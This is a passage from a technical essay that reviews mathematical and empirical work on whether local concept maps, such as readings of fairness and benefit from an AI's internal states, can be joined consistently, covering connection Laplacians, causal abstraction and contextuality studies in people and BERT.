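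Relabelling the root would not help, because the same change would spread to every region. Choosing another tree can change which edge fails but not whether any edge fails, so the failing edge is not necessarily the one with a mistake. With n regions and m overlaps, the tree has n − 1 edges, which leaves m − n + 1 overlaps to check. Thirty regions in a ring need only one check. If the translations are exact, this procedure finds every inconsistency, including those the cohomological obstruction class can miss, because each label has exactly one counterpart in the next region.

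### Three regions in a ring

Suppose three regions overlap in pairs, with no state in all three. The translations are +1 between regions 1 and 2, +1 between 2 and 3, and −1 between 1 and 3. A consistent assignment gives region i a number xᵢ, representing the same global label written in that region's convention. This requires

$$x_1 = x_2, \qquad x_2 = x_3, \qquad x_1 = -x_3$$

The first two equations give x₁ = x₃, and the third then gives x₁ = −x₁. All three numbers must be 0, so no sign convention works. The spanning-tree procedure gives the same answer, because if the tree consists of the two +1 edges, no labels need to change and the remaining edge fails.

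The *connection Laplacian* puts all these equations into one matrix. Each diagonal entry is the number of neighbours a region has, and the entry for overlapping regions i and j is −gᵢⱼ. For the ring,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying out shows that L adds up the squared mismatches on the edges:

$$x^{\top} L x = (x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_2 - x_3)^2 + (x_1 + x_3)^2$$

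A non-zero vector x is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ if Lx = λx, and its total squared mismatch is λ times its squared length. The eigenvalues of L are 1, 1 and 4, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). None of the eigenvalues is 0, so no non-zero assignment is consistent. If all three translations are +1, the two off-diagonal entries equal to 1 become −1. The eigenvalues are then 0, 3 and 3, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1, 1), so using the same label everywhere is consistent.

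The invented triangle of autonomy, benefit and fairness has the same structure, except that its points are concepts instead of regions. If we write it as a liar cycle by replacing benefit with "no benefit", two of the translations are +1 and one is −1, so the eigenvalues are again 1, 1 and 4.

If each reading has d numbers and the translations are rotations, each entry of L becomes a d × d block. A connected network has a global labelling exactly when L has d zero eigenvalues. With fewer, only part of the reading has a consistent meaning. For example, if the only loop in a network rotates three-dimensional readings around an axis, the component along the axis keeps its meaning. That component gives one zero eigenvalue, and the other two components do neither.

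### Small eigenvalues in noisy data

Rotations estimated from a finite sample almost never cancel exactly around a loop. The lowest eigenvalue will therefore usually be above zero even if a global labelling exists, and we cannot tell from its size alone whether one exists.

Take a ring of n regions in which the readings are directions in a plane and the holonomy is a rotation by φ, up to 180°. The best compromise spreads this rotation evenly, leaving an angle of φ/n on each edge. The squared distance between two directions of length 1 at an angle θ is 2 − 2cos θ, and there are as many edges as regions, so the lowest eigenvalue is

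$$\lambda_{\min} = 2 - 2\cos(\varphi/n)$$

The eigenvalue is about 0.011 both for three regions with a rotation of 18° and for thirty regions with a complete reversal. The first case may be a small measurement error, but in the second a label returns with the opposite meaning. Researchers should therefore report the holonomy of the loops as well as the eigenvalue.

The same formula holds, with φ = 180°, for a ring of signs with an odd number of reversals. For three regions it gives 1, as in the example. For thirty regions, the best assignment is close to consistent only because its numbers shrink towards zero and then change sign. Numbers near zero are useless as labels, so it helps to check whether the entries of the lowest eigenvector have similar sizes.

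There is also a limit on how much of the eigenvalue estimation error can explain. Suppose a global labelling exists, and each estimated translation moves a vector of length 1 by at most ε from its correct position. Giving each region a correctly translated vector of length 1 produces a squared mismatch of at most ε² on each of the m edges. The squared length of the whole assignment is n, so

$$\lambda_{\min} \le \frac{m}{n}\,\varepsilon^2$$

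A larger eigenvalue cannot come from errors of that size. In the ring of three with eigenvalue 1, ε would have to be at least 1, so at least one translation would have to be off by at least 60°. In the ring of thirty, errors of 6° on each edge would produce a complete reversal if they all went in the same direction. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 6° would rarely do so, because they would typically add up to about 33° around the ring.

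Errors in signs are different because a sign is either right or wrong. An odd number of wrong signs in a ring reverses the conclusion about whether a global labelling exists. If each sign has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong about 6% of the time in a ring of three regions and 35% of the time in a ring of thirty. Each translation in a long ring therefore needs strong evidence.

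Rounding error can also change the count of zero eigenvalues. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, computed the eigenvalues of a Laplacian for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted any below 0.000001 as zero. They found 49, but exact arithmetic gave 50, because rounding error had turned one of the zeros into about 0.000004.

### Networks of causal abstractions

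The translations so far lose no information, but a translation from a detailed model to a human concept usually loses some. In *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025) study networks of such lossy translations, without assuming that one true model underlies all the others. Each point is an agent with its own causal model, and each edge is a causal abstraction, which maps a detailed causal model to a coarser one.

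They assume that every abstraction is linear and divides the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable. In the cases they study, each agent's data follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, though they state that the theory holds for other mixtures. They don't need to know the causal graphs, observe any interventions, or sample the agents' data jointly. The network therefore compares probability distributions. Agreement between these distributions doesn't by itself show that the agents would predict the same effects of an intervention.

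A matrix V embeds the coarse model in the detailed one, and its transpose maps back. D'Acunto and colleagues call a network consistent if embedding and then abstracting returns every coarse model unchanged, which they show is equivalent to

$$V^{\top} V = I$$

on each edge. This is a condition on single edges, so a network can be consistent in their sense and still have no global section. For a connected and consistent network, they prove that a global section exists exactly when the connection Laplacian has at least one zero eigenvalue. The number of zero eigenvalues is at most the number of variables in the coarsest model. It reaches that maximum exactly when one can get from the coarsest model to every other by steps that each add detail.

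Because these translations lose information, a network can lack a global labelling even if it has no loops. Suppose two models with one variable each embed in the same two-variable model along different directions. The two lines meet only at zero, so no non-zero assignment fits both, even though the network is a tree. With reversible translations, a tree always has a global labelling.

Partial agreement is also possible. In one example from D'Acunto and colleagues, two models with two variables each embed as planes in a model with three variables. The planes meet in a line, and the Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue. The researchers then repeatedly mixed each model's distribution with the translated distributions of its neighbours. After 100 steps the network had reached a global section, but every distribution in it lay on a line, because the distributions could agree only if variation in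 all other directions was removed.

D'Acunto and colleagues' main application is a simulated trading system with five agents, based on the daily returns of US industry portfolios. The data group the industries into five broad portfolios and, more finely, into ten. The coarsest agent uses only the five broad portfolios, and its model combines a downturn based on 2022, a mixed market based on 2023 and an upturn based on 2020. The researchers produced the other four agents' distributions by passing this agent's distribution through maps they had chosen in advance.

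Given the five distributions and the grouping of the industries, their algorithm recovered every connection in the network. The entries of the learned maps differed slightly from the originals, which led to different investments in individual portfolios but similar totals for each broad group. One agent, for example, had 35% in one group and 65% in another under the original maps, and nearly the same split under the learned ones.

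The network in this test was built to have a global section, so the test shows only that the algorithm can recover a network of that kind. It doesn't show what the method would output if the agents' models could not fit together. The closest case is a simulation with a single pair of models, where the coarse distribution did not come from a valid abstraction. The best map the algorithm found left a mismatch above 0.1, compared with less than 0.0001 when a valid abstraction existed.

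### Loops of paraphrases and layers

Grant and Wang apply related mathematics to language models. If two sentences are paraphrases, their activations should agree on whatever represents the shared meaning. A language model processes each sentence through a sequence of layers, so one can also compare how the two sentences' activations change from one layer to the next.

The researchers used 30 pairs of paraphrases and six language models with up to eight billion parameters. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the activations over the words and compressed the result to eight numbers. Their graph has a point for each sentence in each layer. Edges join the two paraphrases within a layer, and the same sentence in neighbouring layers. With two layers, each pair of paraphrases forms a square, giving 30 loops.

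Each edge's value is the difference between the readings at its two ends. For edges between layers, the readings were first translated with the rotation that best aligned the two layers over all 60 sentences. The *harmonic mass* is the share of the squared edge values that cannot be explained as differences between values assigned to the points. It is zero if the edge values add up to zero around every loop. With two layers, random edge values would give an average harmonic mass of 0.25.

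To measure how easily steering disrupts a model, they added a random vector to its activations, scaled to 0.3 times the activations' length, and counted how often the model's continuation of a factual prompt still contained the right answer.

| Model | Harmonic mass, two layers | Facts kept under random steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 39.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 36.0% |
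| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.079 | 4.2% |

Models with a higher harmonic mass generally kept fewer facts. The rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility is 0.90, and about 1.4% of random orderings would give a correlation this strong. But six models are a very small sample, and Grant and Wang say they would need more before using the measure for prediction. The three models with low mass stay below the other three when the measurement uses up to eight layers or keeps more numbers per sentence. With sixteen layers, however, Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest mass of the five models measured. GPT-2's score is also hard to interpret, because in a separate test it gave the right answer only 15% of the time without interference, compared with about 47% for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

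Harmonic mass is not the same as holonomy. Let y and y′ be the readings of two paraphrases in one layer, and R the rotation to the next. Adding up the edge values around the square cancels the next layer's readings and leaves

$$(y' - y) - R\,(y' - y)$$

This is non-zero whenever R changes the difference between the paraphrases. But R is the same for both sentences, so moving up a layer with one sentence and back down with the other undoes the rotation. The holonomy of every square is therefore trivial by construction, and rotating the next layer's coordinates back by R would make the harmonic mass zero. A high value shows that the two layers' coordinates are rotated relative to each other in directions where paraphrases differ, not that a global labelling is impossible.

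Much of the paper concerns single layers, where each sentence is joined only to its paraphrase. Such a graph has no loops, so its first cohomology group is zero. Grant and Wang still call the directions in which paraphrases differ most "H1 directions", after the usual symbol for that group, but they state that these are not cohomology classes. Zeroing the activations that vary most between paraphrases changed the models' outputs 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as zeroing comparison activations. This shows that wording-dependent activations strongly influence the output, but it is not evidence that local maps fail to join.

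They also measured holonomy directly in four of the models. They arranged paraphrases of 60 facts in rings and connected facts of the same kind, such as countries and their capitals. Each sentence had its own compression to eight numbers and each edge had its own rotation, so the rotations around a loop did not have to cancel out. On a scale where no change is 0 and a random rotation averages about 4, the loops scored between 2.5 and 3.1.

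These scores did not differ significantly, in any model, from the 2.4 to 2.8 obtained by randomly reassigning the paraphrases among facts of the same kind. Each rotation was estimated from at most six samples, too few to determine it in eight dimensions, and the scores fell as the number of samples rose from two to six. At least part of the measured holonomy was therefore estimation error. Grant and Wang detected no dependence on the particular facts, and they did not test value concepts.

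## Joined maps that must preserve cause and effect

A single function joined from local maps is enough to read concepts from an AI's states, but not to choose actions. If an AI acts to increase fairness or benefit, the map must also correctly represent what each action would change.

### Intervening and mapping in either order

A causal model has a rule, called a *mechanism*, for computing each variable from its causes. An *intervention* replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with fixed values and leaves the rest alone. Let M be the AI's causal model of the world and H people's causal model of the concepts they care about. A map τ translates states of M into states of H (this is the concept map), while δ translates inputs and ω translates interventions. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the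 basic condition for causal abstraction as

$$\tau\big(M_i(b)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

for every input b and every intervention i. On the left, we intervene in the AI's model and then read the concepts from the result. On the right, we translate first and then intervene in the human model. The condition is that both orders give the same answer.

Someone who approves a plan because of its effect on fairness relies on this equation. The AI carries out the plan according to M, while the person predicts its effect with H. If the two sides of the equation differ, the plan can have an effect the person did not approve, even if τ maps every existing state correctly.

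A map can match the observed frequencies without preserving cause and effect. In a standard example that Sargsyan verifies with a proof assistant, a hidden cause U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy it. U could stand for good care, X for a satisfied patient and Y for recovery. Every satisfied patient recovers, so observing X = 1 makes recovery certain. But setting X to 1, perhaps by flattering the patient, leaves the probability of recovery at p. A human model in which satisfaction causes recovery would therefore match the observed frequencies but violate the equation.

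*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation also does not specify where each concept is in the AI's model. A *constructive* abstraction adds the requirement that τ compute each concept from its own group of variables, with no variable in two groups.

### An error outside the tested cases

Suppose A and D are whether a patient takes each of two drugs, and B is whether the patient benefits. In the human model, either drug is enough, so B = A or D. In the AI's model, the drugs cancel each other out, so B = A xor D, meaning the patient benefits only when taking exactly one of them. The concept map takes the values of A, D and B from the AI's variables of the same names.

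| A | D | B in the human model | B in the AI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher varies A while holding D at 0, and another varies D while holding A at 0. Both find that the equation holds. Their maps agree on the one case they share, in which the patient gets neither drug, and they join into a function that gives the values of all three concepts in any state. But the equation fails when A and D are both set to 1, because the AI's model then gives B = 0 and the human model gives B = 1.

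Relabelling cannot fix this, because "or" gives 1 for three of the four combinations and "xor" gives 1 for two, and swapping the values of any variable still leaves "xor" with two. The equation also doesn't show which model is wrong. If the drugs do cancel out, people should correct their own model.

The global failure here happened because nobody tested the fourth row. It looks like an obstruction because it follows local success, but no cohomology class can detect the missing row. A class depends only on the recorded data, and both "or" and "xor" reproduce everything the two researchers recorded. Since at least one global model fits that data, every obstruction class is zero.

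The only remedy is to test more combinations of causes, but ten two-valued causes already have 1,024. Switching on one cause at a time covers 11 of them, counting the case with none switched on. Testing every pair as well brings the total to 56, which is enough only if no effect depends on three or more causes acting together.

### Local causal models with no global model

In a true obstruction, the results already recorded rule out every global model. This can't happen within one ordinary causal model without feedback, because each variable has a single mechanism and we can compute the variables in order. *Topos Causal Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) generalises such models using category theory, the abstract study of structures and the maps between them, and describes local mechanisms as assembling into a unique global function. Sargsyan objects that this programme has no proof that local models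 over a cover can always be assembled, and gives a counterexample.

The counterexample is Specker's triangle. Sargsyan's program checks that the three local records are possible and compatible, and that no global assignment fits them all. It also checks a second proof, by holonomy, which relies on the odd number of pairs that must differ. For three variables in a triangle, Sargsyan also verifies the converse, that a global assignment exists if an even number of pairs must differ and the rest must match.

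Sargsyan built this example by hand and doesn't claim that such failures are common. The example lists only which values can occur together and contains no mechanisms or interventions.

A causal version is easy to write. Suppose researchers learn from care decisions that benefit is the opposite of autonomy, from allocation decisions that fairness is the opposite of benefit, and from enforcement decisions that fairness is the opposite of autonomy. Each mechanism passes every test in its own setting. If we set autonomy to 1, the first two mechanisms give benefit 0 and fairness 1, but the third gives fairness 0, so the two mechanisms for fairness cannot both belong to one model. Further tests can only show which mechanism stops working outside its setting, whereas in the drug example another test could have confirmed the joined map.

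### Loops in a causal graph

Wu, Xie and Li (2026), in *Cohomological Obstructions to Global Counterfactuals*, argue more broadly that locally consistent mechanisms can fail to give a coherent global *counterfactual*, a description of what would have happened if something had been different. They argue that this can happen when the causal graph has a loop once the direction of the arrows is ignored. Their main example has arrows from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. Many realistic causal graphs contain such loops, so the claim would matter a great deal if loops alone were enough to cause this failure.

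The result depends on the unusual assumption that each arrow has its own deterministic, reversible mechanism, which produces the child's whole distribution from a single parent. C therefore has two complete mechanisms, as fairness does in the causal triangle. In an ordinary causal model, C has one mechanism that takes both A and B as inputs, and the loop causes no difficulty.

Even with this assumption, a loop doesn't imply a conflict. Wu and colleagues define an obstruction as a non-zero first cohomology group and state that it always leaves a mismatch that no choice of distributions can remove, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose A, B and C have the same distribution and every arrow copies its parent, so all three mechanisms hold exactly. If we change the three distributions slightly, by a, b and c, the mismatches on the arrows are a − b, b − c and a − c. The third is the sum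 of the first two. But their graph has no filled triangle, so every triple of mismatches counts as a cocycle, including (0, 0, 1), which no such changes can produce. The group is therefore non-zero although nothing conflicts. A non-zero group shows that a conflict is possible on this graph, but only a non-zero class computed from the actual mechanisms would show that there is one.

Their experiments don't close this gap. In a simulation, the path through B places C at an offset of (8, 0) from A, while the direct arrow places it at (0, 8). Their method reduced the total squared mismatch from 128.4 to 45.5. This is close to the minimum of 128/3, or about 42.7, which comes from dividing the (8, −8) difference between the two routes evenly among the three arrows. But the method achieved this partly by moving A from about (0, 0) to (1, −1.5). An intervention on A would hold A fixed, so we can't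 learn from this compromise what the intervention would do.

In a second experiment, using data on gene activity in blood cells, Wu and colleagues treat the nearly empty region between two cell types as an obstruction, but a gap in the data is not a loop in a causal graph. In a third experiment, they added a false arrow designed to conflict with the others, which raised their mismatch score from 5.9 to 22.5. Their theorem about false arrows instead assumes mechanisms fitted to the observed distributions, which then satisfy every arrow, including the false ones.

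The paper's points are also all variables in one causal model, and it does not translate between an AI's model and human concepts. But researchers can still apply a useful check from it to concept maps. When separately learned mechanisms lead from one concept to another by two routes, they can intervene on the first concept and compare the results.

### Which maps are allowed

The map in the drug example failed because it took the value of benefit from the AI's variable B. If the map instead computes benefit as "A or D", it gives 1 when the patient takes both drugs, and the equation holds for every intervention on A and D. But the map then doesn't use the AI's prediction about benefit and only repeats the human model's calculation. Requiring a separate group of variables for each concept rules out this map.

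That requirement gives less protection if the map may first transform the AI's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any reversible transformation of the activations in each layer of a neural network, then divide the transformed activations into separate groups. They test such maps with *interchange interventions*. This means running the network on one input, replacing part of its transformed activations with those from a second input, and checking whether the output matches what the proposed algorithm gives after the same swap.

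Under five assumptions, some map of this kind provably passes all such tests for any algorithm and any network. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep all the information about the input, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. Roughly, a complex enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output, and select activations that produce it. Philosophers had long debated whether almost any system can count as carrying out any computation, and some presumed that causal requirements would rule this out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger form of the same difficulty.

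Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. Their language task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names recur, and then picks a name. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained, randomly initialised language models. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after full training.

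The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it works on new cases. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned maps failed. Testing on new inputs is therefore a useful safeguard, though Sutter and colleagues report that their maps did generalise in other experiments. The theorem also doesn't apply to the drug example if B is the output, because it assumes that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs.

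Allowing only linear maps reduces the risk that a map will combine causally unrelated features to imitate a proposed variable, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can do this. In one task, a more flexible map made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Linear maps can also miss a concept that the model represents non-linearly.

A claim that no global map exists must therefore name the class of maps it covers. If no map in a large class works, none in a smaller class within it does, but even if no linear map works, a non-linear one might. The triangle's records are stronger evidence because they rule out every fixed reading, however complicated, provided that all three settings sampled the same states. A successful map, however, is more informative when it comes from a small class.

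### Maps that hold for some inputs only

A causal abstraction is often partly right. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and used linear maps to look for the steps. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no account with a definite intermediate step, such as adding the first two numbers first, was fully accurate. They point out that a success rate of 70% is hard to interpret, because the account could be mostly right or completely misleading.

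*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of examples on which every swap succeeds. In later work, Pîslar and colleagues instead divide the inputs among several simple algorithms, each of which must reach a chosen accuracy on its share. They assign inputs that fit none of these algorithms to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms were perfectly accurate on at most half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%.

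Since the groups of inputs don't overlap, their maps always join into a single function. But the method scores each algorithm only on swaps between inputs in its own group. With two groups of equal size, about half of the possible pairs mix the groups, and nobody has tested what happens when activations from both groups are combined. An AI whose actions combine features of both groups could make the same kind of error as with the two drugs.

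## What has been measured in people and language models

The experiments closest to the question concern opinion polls, characters in a fairy tale, pairs of nouns and physics formulas. None of them extracts value concepts from an AI's model. Some report contextuality, and the source of the correlations is worth checking in each case.

### Polls and a visual illusion

People's answers to a question often depend on the other questions they answer. When a Gallup poll asked whether many white people dislike black people, 42% of respondents said yes if this question came first, and 54% if it came after a question about whether many black people dislike white people. To that other question, 46% said yes if it came first and 56% if it came second.

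Contextuality-by-Default allows for such direct influences by raising the limit of n − 1 in the simple test for rings. Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the probabilities of that test's "match" or "differ" statements. If question i gets the answer "yes" with frequency qᵢ in one context and qᵢ′ in the other, the limit becomes

$$P_1 + \dots + P_n \le n - 1 + \sum_i |q_i - q_i'|$$

The data are contextual if some choice of statements exceeds this limit. When two questions are asked in both orders, the share of people who give the same answer to both would have to change by more than the two "yes" frequencies change in total. In the Gallup poll, that share changed by 1.9 percentage points, from 82.1% to 80.2%, while the two frequencies changed by 22.2 points in total, so the poll shows no contextuality.

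Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, applied the criterion to 73 pairs of questions like this one, each answered by 106 to 927 people. The data stayed below the limit in 67 pairs. Five pairs exceeded it by amounts small enough to be chance. The last exceeded it slightly (p = 0.008), but in 73 tests at least one such result would occur by chance about half the time.

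They also reanalysed an experiment with Schröder's staircase, a drawing that people can see in two ways. About 50 participants in each of three groups judged the staircase at 11 angles, in ascending, descending or random order. They took a different pair from three neighbouring angles for each group, so the pairs form a ring of three. The sum fell short of the limit by about 0.6. The review found no contextuality in any of the behavioural data it examined, and proposed as a working hypothesis that there is none in human behaviour generally.

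The polls are weaker evidence for concept maps than their number suggests, because they cannot produce the kind of failure found in the triangle. Each poll asks the same two questions in both orders, so under the sheaf definition the two records are compatible only if they are identical, and then either one is a global section.

### The Snow Queen experiment

In *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) suspected that earlier experiments had failed because their correlations were too weak to outweigh the direct influences. In one of those experiments, people chose an animal and a sound. They chose the tiger over the cat 86% of the time when the choice of sounds included growling, but 23% when it included meowing.

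The new experiment used characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. The instructions listed four characters and their characteristics. Each respondent then chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, and both choices had to fit the story. The 1,799 people who completed the task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each saw only one of the four contexts.

| Characters offered | Characteristics offered | Correct pairs | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with the first pair |
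|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda, Troll | beautiful, unattractive | Gerda–beautiful, Troll–unattractive | 425 of 447 | 88.7% |
| Gerda, Troll | kind, evil | Gerda–kind, Troll–evil | 429 of 453 | 84.1% |
| Snow Queen, Old Finn Woman | beautiful, unattractive | Snow Queen–beautiful, Finn Woman–unattractive | 410 of 446 | 83.7% |
| Snow Queen, Old Finn Woman | kind, evil | Snow Queen–evil, Finn Woman–kind | 388 of 453 | 62.6% |

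The four choices form a ring. Among the correct answers, every pair follows the story exactly, so the four probabilities add up to 4. The limit would be 3 without signalling, but the frequency of "kind" changed by 46.7 percentage points between its two contexts, and the other three frequencies changed by 30.7 points in total, which raises the limit to 3.774. The sum exceeds this limit by 0.226.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov report twice this excess, 0.452, on a scale with a maximum of 2, with a 99.99% confidence interval from 0.226 to 0.668. When incorrect answers are included, the value is 0.279, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.506. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the result, and the working hypothesis of 2015 was wrong, at least under the definition of contextuality used in Contextuality-by-Default.

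### Whether the instructions build in the result

The instructions told respondents which character goes with which characteristic, and more than 90% complied, so one could object that the respondents did not produce these correlations themselves.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply that following the instructions does not guarantee a positive result. Shifting each share in the table by 7 points in a suitable direction gives data in which every answer is correct and the excess is slightly below zero. They also simulated respondents who always answer correctly, drawing the four shares at random, and about two thirds of the data sets were not contextual.

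This shows that the result could have been negative, but it doesn't show that a positive result reveals much about how people think. Suppose every respondent tosses a coin to pick a character and then looks up the matching characteristic. All frequencies are then one half, there is no signaling, and the value reaches its maximum of 2. People with no opinion about the characters who merely follow the instructions thus produce the strongest possible result. Real respondents scored lower because they had preferences. For example, they chose Gerda much more often than the Troll.

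The coin-tossing respondent works like the two-state machine described earlier. Heads means "kind" when the choice is between Gerda and the Troll, but "evil" when it is between the Snow Queen and the Old Finn Woman. The story is consistent because "kind" describes a different person in each context. Cervantes and Dzhafarov accept that the meaning of the characteristics depends on which characters the respondent can choose from. They add, correctly, that the change in frequencies does not account for all of this dependence, but the instructions account for the rest.

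They also recognize that an influence could leave the frequencies unchanged, in which case their correction would miss it. They expect this to be rare, and say that every example they knew of was "artificially constructed on paper". But their own screen, which showed both choices and the rule connecting them, seems to be a counterexample.

Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, extended the design to six more crowdsourced experiments and reported contextuality beyond direct influences. Four experiments have three questions in a ring, like the triangle of autonomy, benefit and fairness, and two have four. The researchers again based the design on the criterion, aiming for strong correlations with an odd number of mismatches. The results therefore demonstrate that human choices can produce such data, but they are poor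 evidence of how often this happens when nobody designs the questions for it.

Basieva and colleagues interpret their finding modestly, stating that ordinary psychological models are compatible with both contextual and non-contextual data and that there is no general reason to find contextuality strange. *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences* (2019), a published comment, calls their evidence conclusive but questions whether contextuality could ever be observed in human decisions. It treats signalling as only one form of direct influence and argues that researchers must justify or test the assumption that the other forms are absent.

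### Word choices by BERT

The largest study of a language model, measured by the number of cases, builds in its correlations in a similar way. In *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield gave BERT three short texts about the same two nouns, such as "apple" and "strawberry". Each text had a blank that either noun could fill:

1. The blank is red, and the same one is round.
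2. The blank is round, and the same one is sweet.
3. The blank is sweet, and the other one is red.

The adjectives act as the concepts, and the two nouns are their possible values. The sentences cannot all be true. If the apple is red, it is round and therefore sweet, but then the strawberry is red according to the third sentence.

The researchers took adjectives and nouns from Simple English Wikipedia. For each of 866,108 noun pairs, they used the five most frequent adjectives that the nouns shared. Three of the five adjectives can fill the template in 60 ways, which gives 51,966,480 cases. Of these, 77,118 were contextual under the sheaf method and 36,938,948 under Contextuality-by-Default.

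BERT supplied only one number for each sentence, the probability p that the blank is the first noun rather than the second. The words "same" and "other" determined the rest. In the first sentence, "red" and "round" both refer to the first noun with probability p and both refer to the second with probability 1 − p. The other two combinations got a probability of 0 without being measured. The statements therefore hold with certainty in every case, the contextual fraction is always 1, and only the amount of signalling varies.

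The two methods allow very different amounts of signalling. With three contexts, the sheaf criterion requires the contextual fraction to be more than six times the signalling fraction, so the signalling fraction must be below 1/6. Here, p must lie between about 42% and 58% in all three sentences, which means BERT must be almost undecided in each.

Under Contextuality-by-Default, the sum of the statements' probabilities is 3 and the limit is 2 plus the total change in frequency. A case is therefore contextual whenever

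$$|p_1 - p_2| + |p_2 - p_3| + |p_1 + p_3 - 1| < 1$$

Suppose BERT chooses the first noun with probability 0.99 in every sentence. The first two terms are 0 and the third is 0.98, so the case narrowly counts as contextual. Lo and colleagues suggest that BERT often strongly prefers the same noun in all three sentences. Most of their cases do lie close to this borderline, where the signalling fraction is near its maximum of 1.

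If the three probabilities were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each would have a one-in-six chance of falling in the range that the sheaf criterion requires for contextuality, so 1 case in 216, or 0.46%, would be contextual, compared with 0.15% for BERT. Under the other criterion, two thirds of random cases would be contextual, compared with 71% for BERT. The two-thirds figure follows because the share of values of p₂ that satisfy the inequality averages 1 − m, where m is the larger of the distances of p₁ and p₃ from 1/2, and m averages 1/3.

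So the counts mostly reflect how the template treats BERT's preferences, and a large count doesn't require any special property of the model. Restricting the data to the 1% most similar noun pairs raised the rates to 0.50% and 82%. This makes sense, since BERT should have a weaker preference between "railroad" and "railway". But "memory" and "saint" are also contextual under both methods, with the adjectives "great", "important" and "certain". The distance between BERT's internal vectors for the two nouns was the best predictor that Lo and colleagues tested, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in signalling across the full data and about 8% among the similar nouns.

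The methods differ in the same way on the Snow Queen data. Among the correct answers, the only compatible records with the same zeros as the data split each context evenly between its two correct pairs. The rarest correct pair, Troll–unattractive, has a frequency of 11.3%, so compatible records can account for at most 0.113/0.5 = 22.6% of the data. The signalling fraction is therefore 0.774, well above the limit of 1/8 that the sheaf criterion sets for four contexts. The main positive result in people would thus be negative under the sheaf criterion, which was the stricter method for BERT.

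BERT dates from 2018 and fills in blanks, whereas most current language models generate text from left to right. Lo and colleagues leave tests on such models to future work, and these tests would need carefully designed prompts. They also have not yet collected human judgements on the same sentences. Grant and Wang's experiment with paraphrases used larger models but did not test separate concepts in overlapping groups.

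### A score for changes of scientific theory

In *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, Olivieri and Hernández (May 2026) use ranges of physical conditions as the contexts. They ask when a theory that works in one range can be adjusted to fit another, and when it needs a new idea. For example, adding velocities works at low speeds, but speeds near that of light require Einstein's formula, which includes a maximum speed.

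Each test problem has data from four contexts. The source is where the old theory works, the target is where it may fail, and the overlap lies between them. The fourth context, validation, is not used to choose a theory. For each candidate formula, the method fits one version to the source data and another to the target data, then measures how much their predictions differ on the overlap, a difference called the gluing term. The full score adds prediction errors, violations of physical constraints, failure to recover the old theory where it worked, and a penalty the researchers set by hand for new ideas. The method chooses the candidate with the lowest score.

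In one velocity problem, simple addition scored 3.870, a polynomial correction 0.771 and Einstein's formula 0.401. The method chose the intended formula in 27 of 30 problems from six areas of physics, and in all 30 it correctly classified the required change as an adjustment or a new idea.

Gluing contributed little. Ranking the candidates by their error on the target data alone also found 27 of the 30 formulas, though it got the type of change right in only 27 problems. Adding the gluing term to the prediction errors was enough to raise the number of correct types to 30. But removing the term from the full score raised correct formulas to 29 and lowered correct types to 29. With 30 problems, differences of one or two mean little.

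The researchers supplied three to five candidates for each problem, and the program fitted curves to them. No AI agent took part, despite the paper's title. Olivieri and Hernández describe the work as a controlled test of one diagnostic step and leave inventing candidates to later research.

Their obstruction also differs from contextuality because it grows when two local versions disagree on their overlap, whereas a contextual family agrees on every overlap. The score therefore could not detect a failure like the triangle, but it could help to show that a reading of fairness learned in care decisions does not carry over to allocation decisions.

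### What a direct test on value concepts would need

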